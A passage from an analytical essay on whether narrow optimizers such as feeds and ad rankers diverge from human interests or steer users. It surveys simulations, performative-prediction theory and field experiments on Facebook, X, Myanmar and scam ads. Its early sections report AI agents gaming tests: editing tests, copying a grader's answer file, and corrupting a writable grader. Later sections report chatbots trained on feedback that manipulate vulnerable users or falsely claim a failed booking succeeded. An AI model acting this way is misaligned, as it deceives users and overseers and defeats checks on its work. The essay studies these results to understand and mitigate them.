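Four environments are enough to refute the idea that proxies diverge only when a system has a broad action space, but they can't show how often proxies diverge in narrow action spaces generally. None of the four has an outcome that represents extinction, a condition Kovarik and colleagues set, so they provide almost no evidence of how severe the divergence can become.

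### Removing actions from AI agents, and adding one

More recent experiments change what language-model agents can do. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents programming tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. For example, the written specification might require a function to return 4 while a test required 5. The agents had instructions to follow the specification when the two conflicted, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated.

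In a version with 349 realistic tasks and contradictory tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time when it could read and edit the tests. Making the tests read-only worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing an object that counts as equal to whatever a test expects. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

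These results fit the view that fewer options mean less proxy failure, but they also show how easily an optimizer can switch to another option. The agents could still write any code. Hiding the tests also removed information, so having fewer actions wasn't the only cause of the drop in cheating.

Zhong and colleagues also gave agents the option to stop and report that a task needed human attention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A wider action space therefore sometimes makes a system safer, because it provides a harmless alternative to gaming the score. An ad ranker's equivalent would be showing no ad, though a ranker rewarded only for clicks would gain no reward by using that option.

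In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on office-like computing tasks that the models could complete honestly. In one case, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, but it found the answer file that the grading system used and copied the answers from it. When Thaman removed access to such files, the same agent did the work honestly.

Across all the models, reducing file access cut the rate of such exploits from 6.5% to 4.1%. Adding three other protections, including stricter checks on each step and a grader that the agent couldn't alter, reduced it to 0.8%. The models' success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If each protection had blocked the same share of exploits whether or not the others were present, the four together would have reduced the rate only to about 1.3%. They may have worked better together because an agent blocked from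 using one exploit can often use another.

With the same list of actions, the models still cheated more often in some conditions than in others. Exploit rates rose sharply when a chain of tasks reached five steps, the first length at which the agent had to produce something it couldn't check for itself. They also rose when Thaman made the honest solution harder without adding any new shortcuts. o3's rate went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's went from zero to 1.8%, though the change for Sonnet is too small to mean much by itself.

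Researchers can also create reward hacking by adding a single permission. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a model write access to the program that grades it, so the model can corrupt the grader and get high scores for wrong answers. The paper studies changing the model's internal representations as a remedy, but acknowledges that restricting the model's access to the tests is generally simpler in practice.

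These experiments are good evidence that removing a dangerous action prevents the failures that depend on it, but they are weak evidence about ad rankers, because even the most restricted agents in them could run programs of their own. They also measure how often agents cheat, and an agent that cheats half as often doesn't necessarily do half as much damage.

A more direct test would keep the proxy, the network and the training fixed, and vary the number of options separately from their reach. In the epidemic simulation, for example, researchers could let one policy choose among three changes to the restrictions and another among thirty, then run each policy twice, once with restrictions that cover one neighborhood and once with restrictions that cover the whole city. If the damage depended mainly on how much of the city the restrictions covered, reducing the number of options would offer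 little protection.

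## Whether a narrow optimizer steers people or affects them by accident

A feed that maximizes clicks could make its users more partisan in two ways. It could show more partisan articles because they get clicks today, and its users' politics would change as a by-product. This is a *side effect*, a change that a system causes but that plays no part in how it chooses its actions. The feed could also show those articles *because* partisan users will click more next month, as Russell fears. This is *steering*, choosing actions for the change they cause in people or the world, where that change raises the proxy.

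Ngo and Christiano discussed this difference in the comments under Ngo's 2021 post. Ngo thought that Facebook's newsfeed steers the future toward polarization in a weak sense. Christiano replied that it would do so only if it chose actions for that long-term consequence. He considered the existing feed "roughly the same as a toaster steering the world towards more toast". He was thinking about how the effects change as technology improves. A better toaster browns bread more evenly but is no better at filling the world with toast. Likewise, if a feed polarizes people only because clicks and polarization happen to go together, improving the feed needn't make it better at polarizing them.

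A side effect can still grow as the optimizer improves. If angry articles get the most clicks, a better click predictor will select more of them. But it might also select more recipes, if those get even more clicks, and then polarization would fall. Steering is more predictable, because a better optimizer is better at producing whatever change in people raises its score. Steering is also harder to stop. Banning political articles should end most of the accidental polarization, but a feed that scores higher when its users are predictable may start turning them into football fanatics, whose clicks are also easy to predict.

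A feed optimized for clicks would not steer toward human extinction, because extinction would end the clicks. It could cause extinction only as a side effect, perhaps of some other change that it did steer toward. But it might steer toward a permanent loss of human control, since people who have lost control of their future may click as much as ever.

### How much a platform can gain by changing its users

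Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power, P, as the largest average change in people's data that any of the firm's actions could cause. They use P to put an upper bound on how much the firm can gain from steering people. They compare two ways a firm that wants accurate predictions could choose a model. It can fit the model to past data, as if people's behavior were fixed, or it can choose the model that predicts best once people have reacted to its release.

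Let φ be the model now in use, θ a possible replacement, and R(φ, θ) the average error of θ on the data that people produce under φ. The error of θ after its release is then

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

Ordinary learning reduces R(φ, θ), the error on existing data. Steering makes the part in brackets negative by moving people toward behavior that is easier to predict.

For example, suppose a third of a video site's users watch two hours a day, a third watch three and a third watch four, and the site can't tell them apart. Its best prediction for everyone is three hours, which is wrong by 40 minutes on average. But suppose releasing a model that predicts four hours leads the site to recommend more videos, until everyone watches four. The prediction is now perfect, and the average user watches an hour more than before.

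Hardt and colleagues prove that

error of the model fitted to past data ≤ lowest possible error after release + 4 × L × P,

where L measures how quickly the error can change as people's data change. In the example, L is 1 and P is one hour, so the site can't gain more than four hours of accuracy from steering. It actually gains 40 minutes. The limit is loose here, but it shrinks to nothing as P does, so a firm that can't change anybody has no reason to try. The theorem sets no minimum, however, and a firm with great power over its users may still gain little by using it.

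Competition can reduce this power. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, people change their behavior to qualify for a service. A monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, as an ad ranker does. If two firms offer equivalent services, each firm's power can fall to zero. But if many firms divide a population among themselves and collude, their small shares of power add up.

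The researchers also derive a lower bound on a search engine's performative power from real searches. Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) had estimated the effect of moving a search ad from the second slot on the page to the first, by comparing ads whose scores were just above and just below the cutoff. The move added 0.0048 clicks per view, which raised clicks per 10,000 views from about 233 to 281, an increase of 21%. The search engine could swap the top two ads for everyone, so its performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048 if the ads one person sees don't affect what others click on.

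If a platform made one such swap a day for each of 3.6 billion users, it would change about 17 million clicks a day. That is considerable power for an optimizer that only orders ads. But the figure measures which ads people click while they're looking at the page, not whether the ads change what people want afterward. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power isn't the same as harm.

### Whether the score rewards changing people

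A system has a reason to change people only if the change affects its score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, check for this with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and which marks the system's decision and its score. A simple diagram of a feed contains these two paths:

- posts shown → clicks
- posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

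The diagram also has arrows from the user's original opinions to their later opinions and to the feed's estimate of the original opinions. The feed uses this estimate to choose posts.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows an incentive to control something if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the score. The user's later opinions are on such a path, so changing them may raise the feed's score. Their original opinions aren't, because the feed can't change the past. For a toaster with a browning sensor, the path runs from the heat to the color of the bread to the sensor's reading. How much toast the household eats isn't on the path, so any effect on it, however large, is a side effect.

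The theorem rules out an incentive when there is no path, but when there is one, it shows only that an incentive exists in at least some situations that fit the diagram, perhaps not in the real one. The diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so a feed that could gain one click in a million by changing people's opinions looks the same as one that could double its clicks. And whoever draws the arrows has to know what causes what.

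Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path by changing the score. The company would train a separate model of each user's preferences and reward the feed for the clicks this model predicts instead of real clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not raise the feed's score. For this to work, the model has to predict what the *original* user would click on, unaffected by earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually.

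*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that the diagram doesn't show whether the company has met this condition. Companies usually build such models from records of past clicks, and the people in those records had seen earlier posts. If posts influenced people differently, the records would be different, and so would the model and the feed's choices. So the feed would still adapt to how its posts influence people, even though the diagram shows no path through their opinions.

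*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) considers a user who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed. If the company keeps scoring the feed against the user's old preferences, the user will keep seeing very little about politics. Scoring it against the user's new preferences would solve this, but then the company has the practical problem of separating the changes that the feed caused from those it didn't.

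### Whether systems learn to steer simulated users

A system may never discover that steering people would help it meet its objective. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose testing whether it has by comparing the policy it learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting its influence. Nobody can run this comparison on real people, because nobody can switch off their capacity to be influenced. The comparison is easy in a simulation, but the designer has to decide how the simulated people change. Simulations can therefore show whether an optimizer finds a way to steer people when one exists, but not whether real people can be steered that way.

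In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trains on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research into how people react to opposing views on social media, but greatly simplified it.

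The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. In the first quarter of the session, it showed a left-wing user mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's politics. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and used the same stages on four users it had not encountered in training. It gave the centrist user what they already liked, because it had no way of polarizing them.

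This is very close to Russell's story, and the recommender had only three options per decision. But a simple alternative that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most-clicked source got a similar number of clicks. The recommender still learned to polarize its users each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. Companies might therefore be able to give up steering without losing many clicks, but they can't assume that a system won't learn to steer just because the gain is small.

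*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders with short and long horizons. The simulated users had tastes that could move around a circle, and users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably than others. The recommender picked one of six mixes of content at each of ten steps. The short-horizon version maximized engagement at the current step, and the long-horizon version maximized total engagement. The researchers also trained versions with a penalty for showing things that users wouldn't have valued with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

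The table shows the average total for each version. Higher numbers in the last two columns mean that users' choices better fit the tastes they would have had if the recommender hadn't changed them.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
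| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing things they would originally have found worthless. The short-horizon version moved people's tastes in the same direction, though less far. It couldn't have been optimizing for later clicks, so this shift was a side effect. The penalty worked much better on the long-horizon version, which could plan to avoid it, but it reduced that version's engagement by 30%.

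The researchers deliberately designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they note that not every real setting does. They also tested whether a company could spot the problem in advance by training a model of users on 7,500 recorded sessions and using it to forecast what each recommender would do. The forecast overrated the long-horizon version, scoring it 1.28 by users' original tastes when the true score was −0.08. It still correctly ranked the version with a penalty above the one without.

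#### Language models and the most vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. Their results show how selectively an optimizer can steer people, but they aren't direct evidence about ad rankers, because a chatbot that can write freely has a broad action space.

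In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as wanting to take drugs again. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the desire, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage them, while it continued to behave well with everyone else. On a platform with 3.6 billion users, 2% would be 72 million people. But the researchers chose that percentage, and the share of real users who would respond this way is unknown.

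An ad ranker can't write a message to a vulnerable person, but it chooses ads separately for each user, so it could show gambling ads to people who can't resist them and shoe ads to everyone else. The average user would notice nothing wrong, and standard tests might not detect the problem. The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored no worse than the original model on tests for flattery and toxic language.

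Attempts to prevent the behavior sometimes changed its form. In another setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of traveling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Steering differs from a toaster's side effect because when the researchers blocked one way of getting the thumbs-up, training produced another.

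The researchers did not test on real users, partly because repeatedly releasing such chatbots would be expensive and might be unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, which used real people as raters and found that training on their ratings can lead language models to mislead them on factual and programming questions. This is less serious than encouraging drug use, but the raters also had an advantage over ordinary users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular person who will rate it.

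### Short horizons and what can undo them

The obvious remedy is to train a system only on immediate results. In the causal diagram, this removes the path from the posts shown now, through the user's later opinions, to the score.

But it removes only the reward for changes that pay off later. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments lasted one or two turns, and the chatbots still learned to manipulate users, because a flattered user gives a thumbs-up right away. Similarly, a ranker could learn to steer people within a single page view by showing an alarming ad that makes them anxious enough to click on it. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

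Keeping an optimizer's horizon short can also be difficult. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a very simple test of this. At every step, a program chooses whether to invest. Investing lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. A program that maximizes only its current reward should never invest, and programs trained in the ordinary way on current reward almost never did.

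The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now invested much of the time. Each program still learned only from its current reward, but those that had happened to invest were scoring better at selection time, so they multiplied. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection.

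Sometimes a program invested even without the selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs it invested 80–90% of the time. A program that usually repeats its last action mostly earns 0 points per step while it keeps investing and −0.5 while it keeps declining. It can therefore credit its present investment with a reward that came from the previous one.

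A proposed fix called context swapping moves the programs between copies of the environment, so that each investment benefits whichever program arrives next. This brought investing down to near the normal level in most versions of the simple test. It didn't work well in a simulation of a news site, where users became more interested in any topic the site recommended and visited less if they disliked what they saw.

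Without context swapping, population-based training made the news site's predictions more accurate and changed its users faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, this training led to larger changes in users only when accuracy was above 60%, and to smaller changes when accuracy was low. This fits Christiano's view that steering gets stronger as systems improve, but the evidence comes from one small simulation in which users would have changed somewhat whatever the site did.

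#### Retraining on new data

Most companies regularly retrain their models on recent data, which reflect the influence of the previous model. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the effect of this retraining. Suppose a site predicts how many hours of political video a person will watch each week, and recommends more of it when the prediction is higher. The person watches one hour, plus half the number of hours predicted. If the site starts by predicting one hour, they watch 1.5. It retrains and predicts 1.5, so they watch 1.75. With each retraining, both numbers get closer to two, where the prediction is correct because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

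The site retrained its model only to keep its predictions up to date, not to increase viewing, but the side effect still grew until it reached a ceiling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give conditions under which retraining always settles like this, mainly that people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. When people react more strongly, a side effect can become very large without any steering. If each predicted hour added 1.1 hours of viewing instead of half an hour, every round of retraining would raise viewing further, until the person ran out of time.

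But retraining doesn't search for the most profitable way to change people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the point where retraining settles to an echo chamber because the data there never contradict the model, even if a different model would do better. In the example of the video site with three groups of users, predicting three hours could remain the best fit to the data forever, and retraining would then never reveal that predicting four would make everyone watch four.

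#### A/B testing

An A/B test could find it, because the site would give each version of its model to a random group of users and keep the version with the better results. Hardt and colleagues count this as optimizing over the changes a model causes. Christiano told Ngo that A/B testing is "much closer to future-steering" than the newsfeed itself.

The length of the test matters a great deal. The feed in the earlier example, which turns a moderate into a partisan, is behind after 20 articles but ahead after 100, so engineers would reject it if they stopped the test at 20 and adopt it if they ran the test to 100. They could train both versions only on the next click and still end up with a feed that makes people partisan, because they chose the version that did better over the longer test.

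This kind of steering is slow, because a test can only select among versions that somebody has already built. It also misses most effects on society as a whole. Suppose one version of a feed helps a reckless leader win an election. Users in both groups now live under that leader, so the election result hardly affects the difference in clicks between them, and the test selects neither for nor against it. Christiano worried about scaling the method up to cover longer periods and effects across many users, instead of assigning each user to a group independently. To select for an effect on elections, a company would have to compare whole countries over several years.

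## Evidence from feeds, rankings and advertisements

Platforms test changes to their feeds all the time but publish few of the results. Most of the public evidence comes from academics, who randomly give some participants a different feed and then survey all the participants. Several of these experiments found no effect on people's politics, and the others found only small ones.

### Turning the algorithm off

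Meta and outside academics jointly ran the largest experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. After three months, their political attitudes, including polarization, had not detectably changed.

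In another experiment from the project, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources in people's Facebook feeds by about a third. Attitudes again stayed the same, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (SD), which is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concludes that the project shows the limits of trying to depolarize people by changing their feeds.

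Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in Science in 2024 that Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced the spread of misinformation. The experiments may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that spread less misinformation than usual, and could have missed effects of the normal algorithm.

### Hostile posts

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues tested whether ranking posts by expected engagement gives people what they want. In February 2023, they had about 800 Twitter users rate the first ten posts in their engagement-ranked feed and the first ten that a chronological feed would have shown them. Among political posts, 62% of those in the engagement-ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile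 to the other side, compared with 38%.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts to the chronological ones overall, but they didn't prefer its political posts, which they said made them feel worse about the other side. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what users wanted overall, but a poor one for political posts. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility, though it may also have shown people more posts from their own side.

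*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) tested how hostile political posts affect people's feelings toward the other party. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X (formerly Twitter) that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and up other people's. On a 100-point scale, those who saw fewer of the posts ended up about two points warmer toward the other party, and those who saw more ended up about two points colder. Each shift was roughly as large as the change in Americans' feelings toward the other party over three years.

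Together, these two studies suggest that engagement ranking should polarize people, because it shows them more hostile posts, which make them dislike the other party. But nobody had tested both steps at once with X's actual algorithm.

### Turning the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

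People who turned on X's algorithm used the platform more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Most of the change seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents. The views of people who turned the algorithm off didn't shift in the other direction.

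Neither group became more or less polarized. For those who turned the algorithm on, the estimated effect on partisanship and hostility to the other party was −0.004 SD, and its P value implies a margin of error of only about 0.04 SD. So the effect that the two earlier studies seemed to predict didn't appear. Piccardi and colleagues may have changed people's exposure to hostile posts more than X's algorithm does. The algorithm also shows over 20% more entertainment than the chronological feed, which might offset some of the hostility. Seven weeks may also be too short, since a University of St.Gallen summary of the study suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

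| Experiment | Participants | Length | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed | 23,391 on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | No detectable change; rules out effects above 0.12 SD |
| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved up or down | 1,256 on X | 10 days, including a week of reranking | About 2 points out of 100 colder or warmer toward the other party; both shifts statistically significant |
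| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | 1,206 on X | 7 weeks | Views 0.12 SD more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21); no change in polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | 3,759 on X | 7 weeks | Views changed by 0.02 SD, which could be chance |

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Those users would keep seeing the activists' posts in the chronological feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched to it (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). In terms of damping, the list of followed accounts doesn't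 return to its earlier state when the pushing stops.

This could also explain why turning the algorithm off on Facebook had no effect. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so also lost the accounts they followed, did find some political effects, such as reduced polarization in 2018. But people who had chosen the chronological feed on X may be easier to influence for reasons the researchers couldn't measure. A cleaner test would turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

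It's also unclear how much of the shift came from maximizing engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so the algorithm did favor engaging posts. But Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects also depend on its owner's preferences. In the data that Milli and colleagues collected a few months earlier, the account with the biggest boost belonged to Elon Musk, who owned the platform. It appeared 1,236 more times in the engagement-ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, compared with 144 more times for the next account. However, an earlier study found that the algorithm already favored right-wing posts when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.

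### What short experiments miss

These experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people for a few weeks or months. They can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed for years, and the effects they miss could make the true influence larger or smaller.

Experiments on individual users can misstate an algorithm's effect on society because they leave out how users influence each other. Suppose an algorithm moves each user's opinion by one point directly, and conversations with other users move it by one more point. If researchers turn the algorithm off for a single user, that user still has the same conversations, so the researchers measure an effect of one point. Turning it off for everyone would have an effect of two points. The experiment can also overstate the effect on society, if someone's new opinions annoy their friends so much that the friends move in the opposite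 direction.

Small effects might also accumulate. Suppose seven weeks of X's algorithm move people by 0.12 SD, and half of any shift fades over the next seven weeks. Constant exposure can then move people by at most 0.12/(1 − 0.5) = 0.24 SD. If 90% of the shift remains, the maximum is 1.2 SD, which would transform a country's politics. But the first weeks could have the largest effect, because the new posts are still a novelty, and the total would then be smaller.

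The X experiment hints at which is closer to the truth. If the algorithm's influence kept growing for years, long-term users should be much more conservative than people who turned the algorithm on seven weeks earlier.

| Opinion at the end of the study | Stayed on the chronological feed | Turned the algorithm on for 7 weeks | Had the algorithm before and kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% |
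| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, which may mean that the algorithm had most of its effect within seven weeks. However, people were not randomly assigned to the last column. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more often had a college degree, among other differences, and these differences could hide a slow drift among long-term users.

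Experiments also don't measure any change the algorithm causes in what people post. Publishers write for the algorithm that most readers have, so even readers with a chronological feed see posts written to rank well. If engagement ranking makes posts angrier, comparing the two feeds will underestimate its effect. But some of the anger would probably remain without the algorithm, since publishers used outrage to compete for attention long before it existed.

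### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The best-known example of publishers adapting to an algorithm followed Facebook's announcement in January 2018 that it would favor "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in September 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. A post with 100 likes would therefore score 100 points, while one with ten likes and ten long, angry comments would score 310.

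The Journal reported that a political party in Poland had told Facebook that the new algorithm caused the party's posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic posts were unusually common among reshares. The company replied that political divisions had been growing for decades and that its ranking wasn't their source.

There is good evidence that Facebook's ranking rewarded anger, but it doesn't show how much angrier politics became as a result. Facebook changed the ranking for users in general, so outsiders have no comparison group, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behavior. Frances Haugen, the former employee who released the documents, testified about them to the US Congress, but no official inquiry has measured the effect.

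The company was also able to reverse parts of the change. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had gradually reduced the weight of the "angry" emoji from five points to zero. People then saw less misinformation and disturbing content but used Facebook as much as before. As in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, the harmful strategy had added little engagement.

### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a feed concerns Facebook's role in the violence in Myanmar. In August 2017, the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and a United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. Facebook's 2018 ranking change can't have caused the violence, which began months earlier, but Facebook was already using engagement to rank posts.

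The UN mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in a country where most users considered Facebook to be the internet. The mission's chairman had said earlier that year that social media played a "determining role". But the mission left open how far posts had led to violence and called for an independent investigation. It also regretted that Facebook couldn't provide data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

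In 2024, UN investigators reported finding more than 10,000 posts containing hate speech on a covert network of 43 Facebook pages with ties to Myanmar's military. In 2018, Facebook had removed military-linked pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed. In an assessment Facebook commissioned that year, the consultancy BSR criticized the company for doing too little to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Poor moderation was part of that failure. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

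Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), concluding that Meta's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had substantially contributed to the atrocities. Its most specific evidence about the algorithm is an internal document about a video of an anti-Rohingya monk. According to the document, over 70% of the video's views came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had just watched another video. The document dates from 2020, three years after the massacres.

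Even a 2017 figure for the share of views that came from the algorithm wouldn't measure how much of the violence it caused. Many people followed the military's pages and would have seen the posts in a chronological feed too. Soldiers did much of the killing, and their commanders could give orders without the feed. The algorithm may still have mattered a great deal, by making neighbors willing to join in and the public willing to approve. The inquiries support the conclusion that Facebook contributed to the atrocities, but none separates the effect of its ranking from the effects of poor moderation and military propaganda.

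### Scam ads and the people who protect a proxy

The harm from Meta's scam ads is easier to measure because it is mostly financial. Reuters reported that Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate rough and said it included many legitimate ads, but he didn't give another figure. The narrower category of "higher risk" scam ads brought in about $7 billion a year. Scammers wouldn't keep paying that much unless they made more from their victims (or paid with stolen money), so victims' losses alone are probably large-scale.

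In one of these scams, people who clicked on a Facebook or Instagram ad ended up in a WhatsApp group, where fake investment advisers persuaded them to buy a Chinese stock at a hugely inflated price. The ad system only had to find people who would click, because the scammers did the persuading. In March 2025, US prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million from the fraud's promoters.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, so many suspected scammers could continue. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, all of them could stay, though about 90 would be defrauding people. Meta charged suspected scammers it didn't ban more to win an auction, which reduces the number of scam ads but raises the income from each one that still wins. Stone said tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

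According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, so the team could have removed at most about 4% of them, measured by revenue. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

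Meta's handling of ads from China comes closest to an experiment. In 2024, banned ads, including scams, made up about 19% of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hadn't ordered Meta to disband it. The ads earned money throughout, and the harm fell quickly while people worked against it but returned after they stopped.

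This is good evidence that a revenue proxy diverged from users' interests, but a narrow optimizer was only part of the cause. People set the 95% threshold and the limit on lost revenue. Their role also weakens Ngo's argument that a narrow system would need general reasoning to defend its metric against opponents. Meta's ad ranker didn't need such reasoning, because managers who wanted the revenue defended the metric. They did plan to give up some of that revenue by reducing the share from scams and banned goods to 5.8% by 2027.

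### Experiments with ads

Ad rankers also influence who learns about an opportunity. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought job ads on Facebook and specified the same target audience for each. The people who saw the ads were 90% male for lumber jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. Because the targeting was the same, the difference must have come from Facebook's own system, which shows ads to the people it predicts are most likely to respond. The experiment measured who saw the ads but not who got the jobs. In 2022, Meta agreed with the US Justice Department to reduce such differences for housing ads.

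Evidence that ads change people's politics is much weaker. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Trump in an experiment with two million voters. Average turnout didn't change, but it rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump.

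Effects that small could still decide a very close election. But that campaign was trying to influence the election, whereas an ad ranker that maximizes clicks would influence one only by accident. The ranker also runs ads for both sides, and their effects partly cancel out.

### Feed design in court

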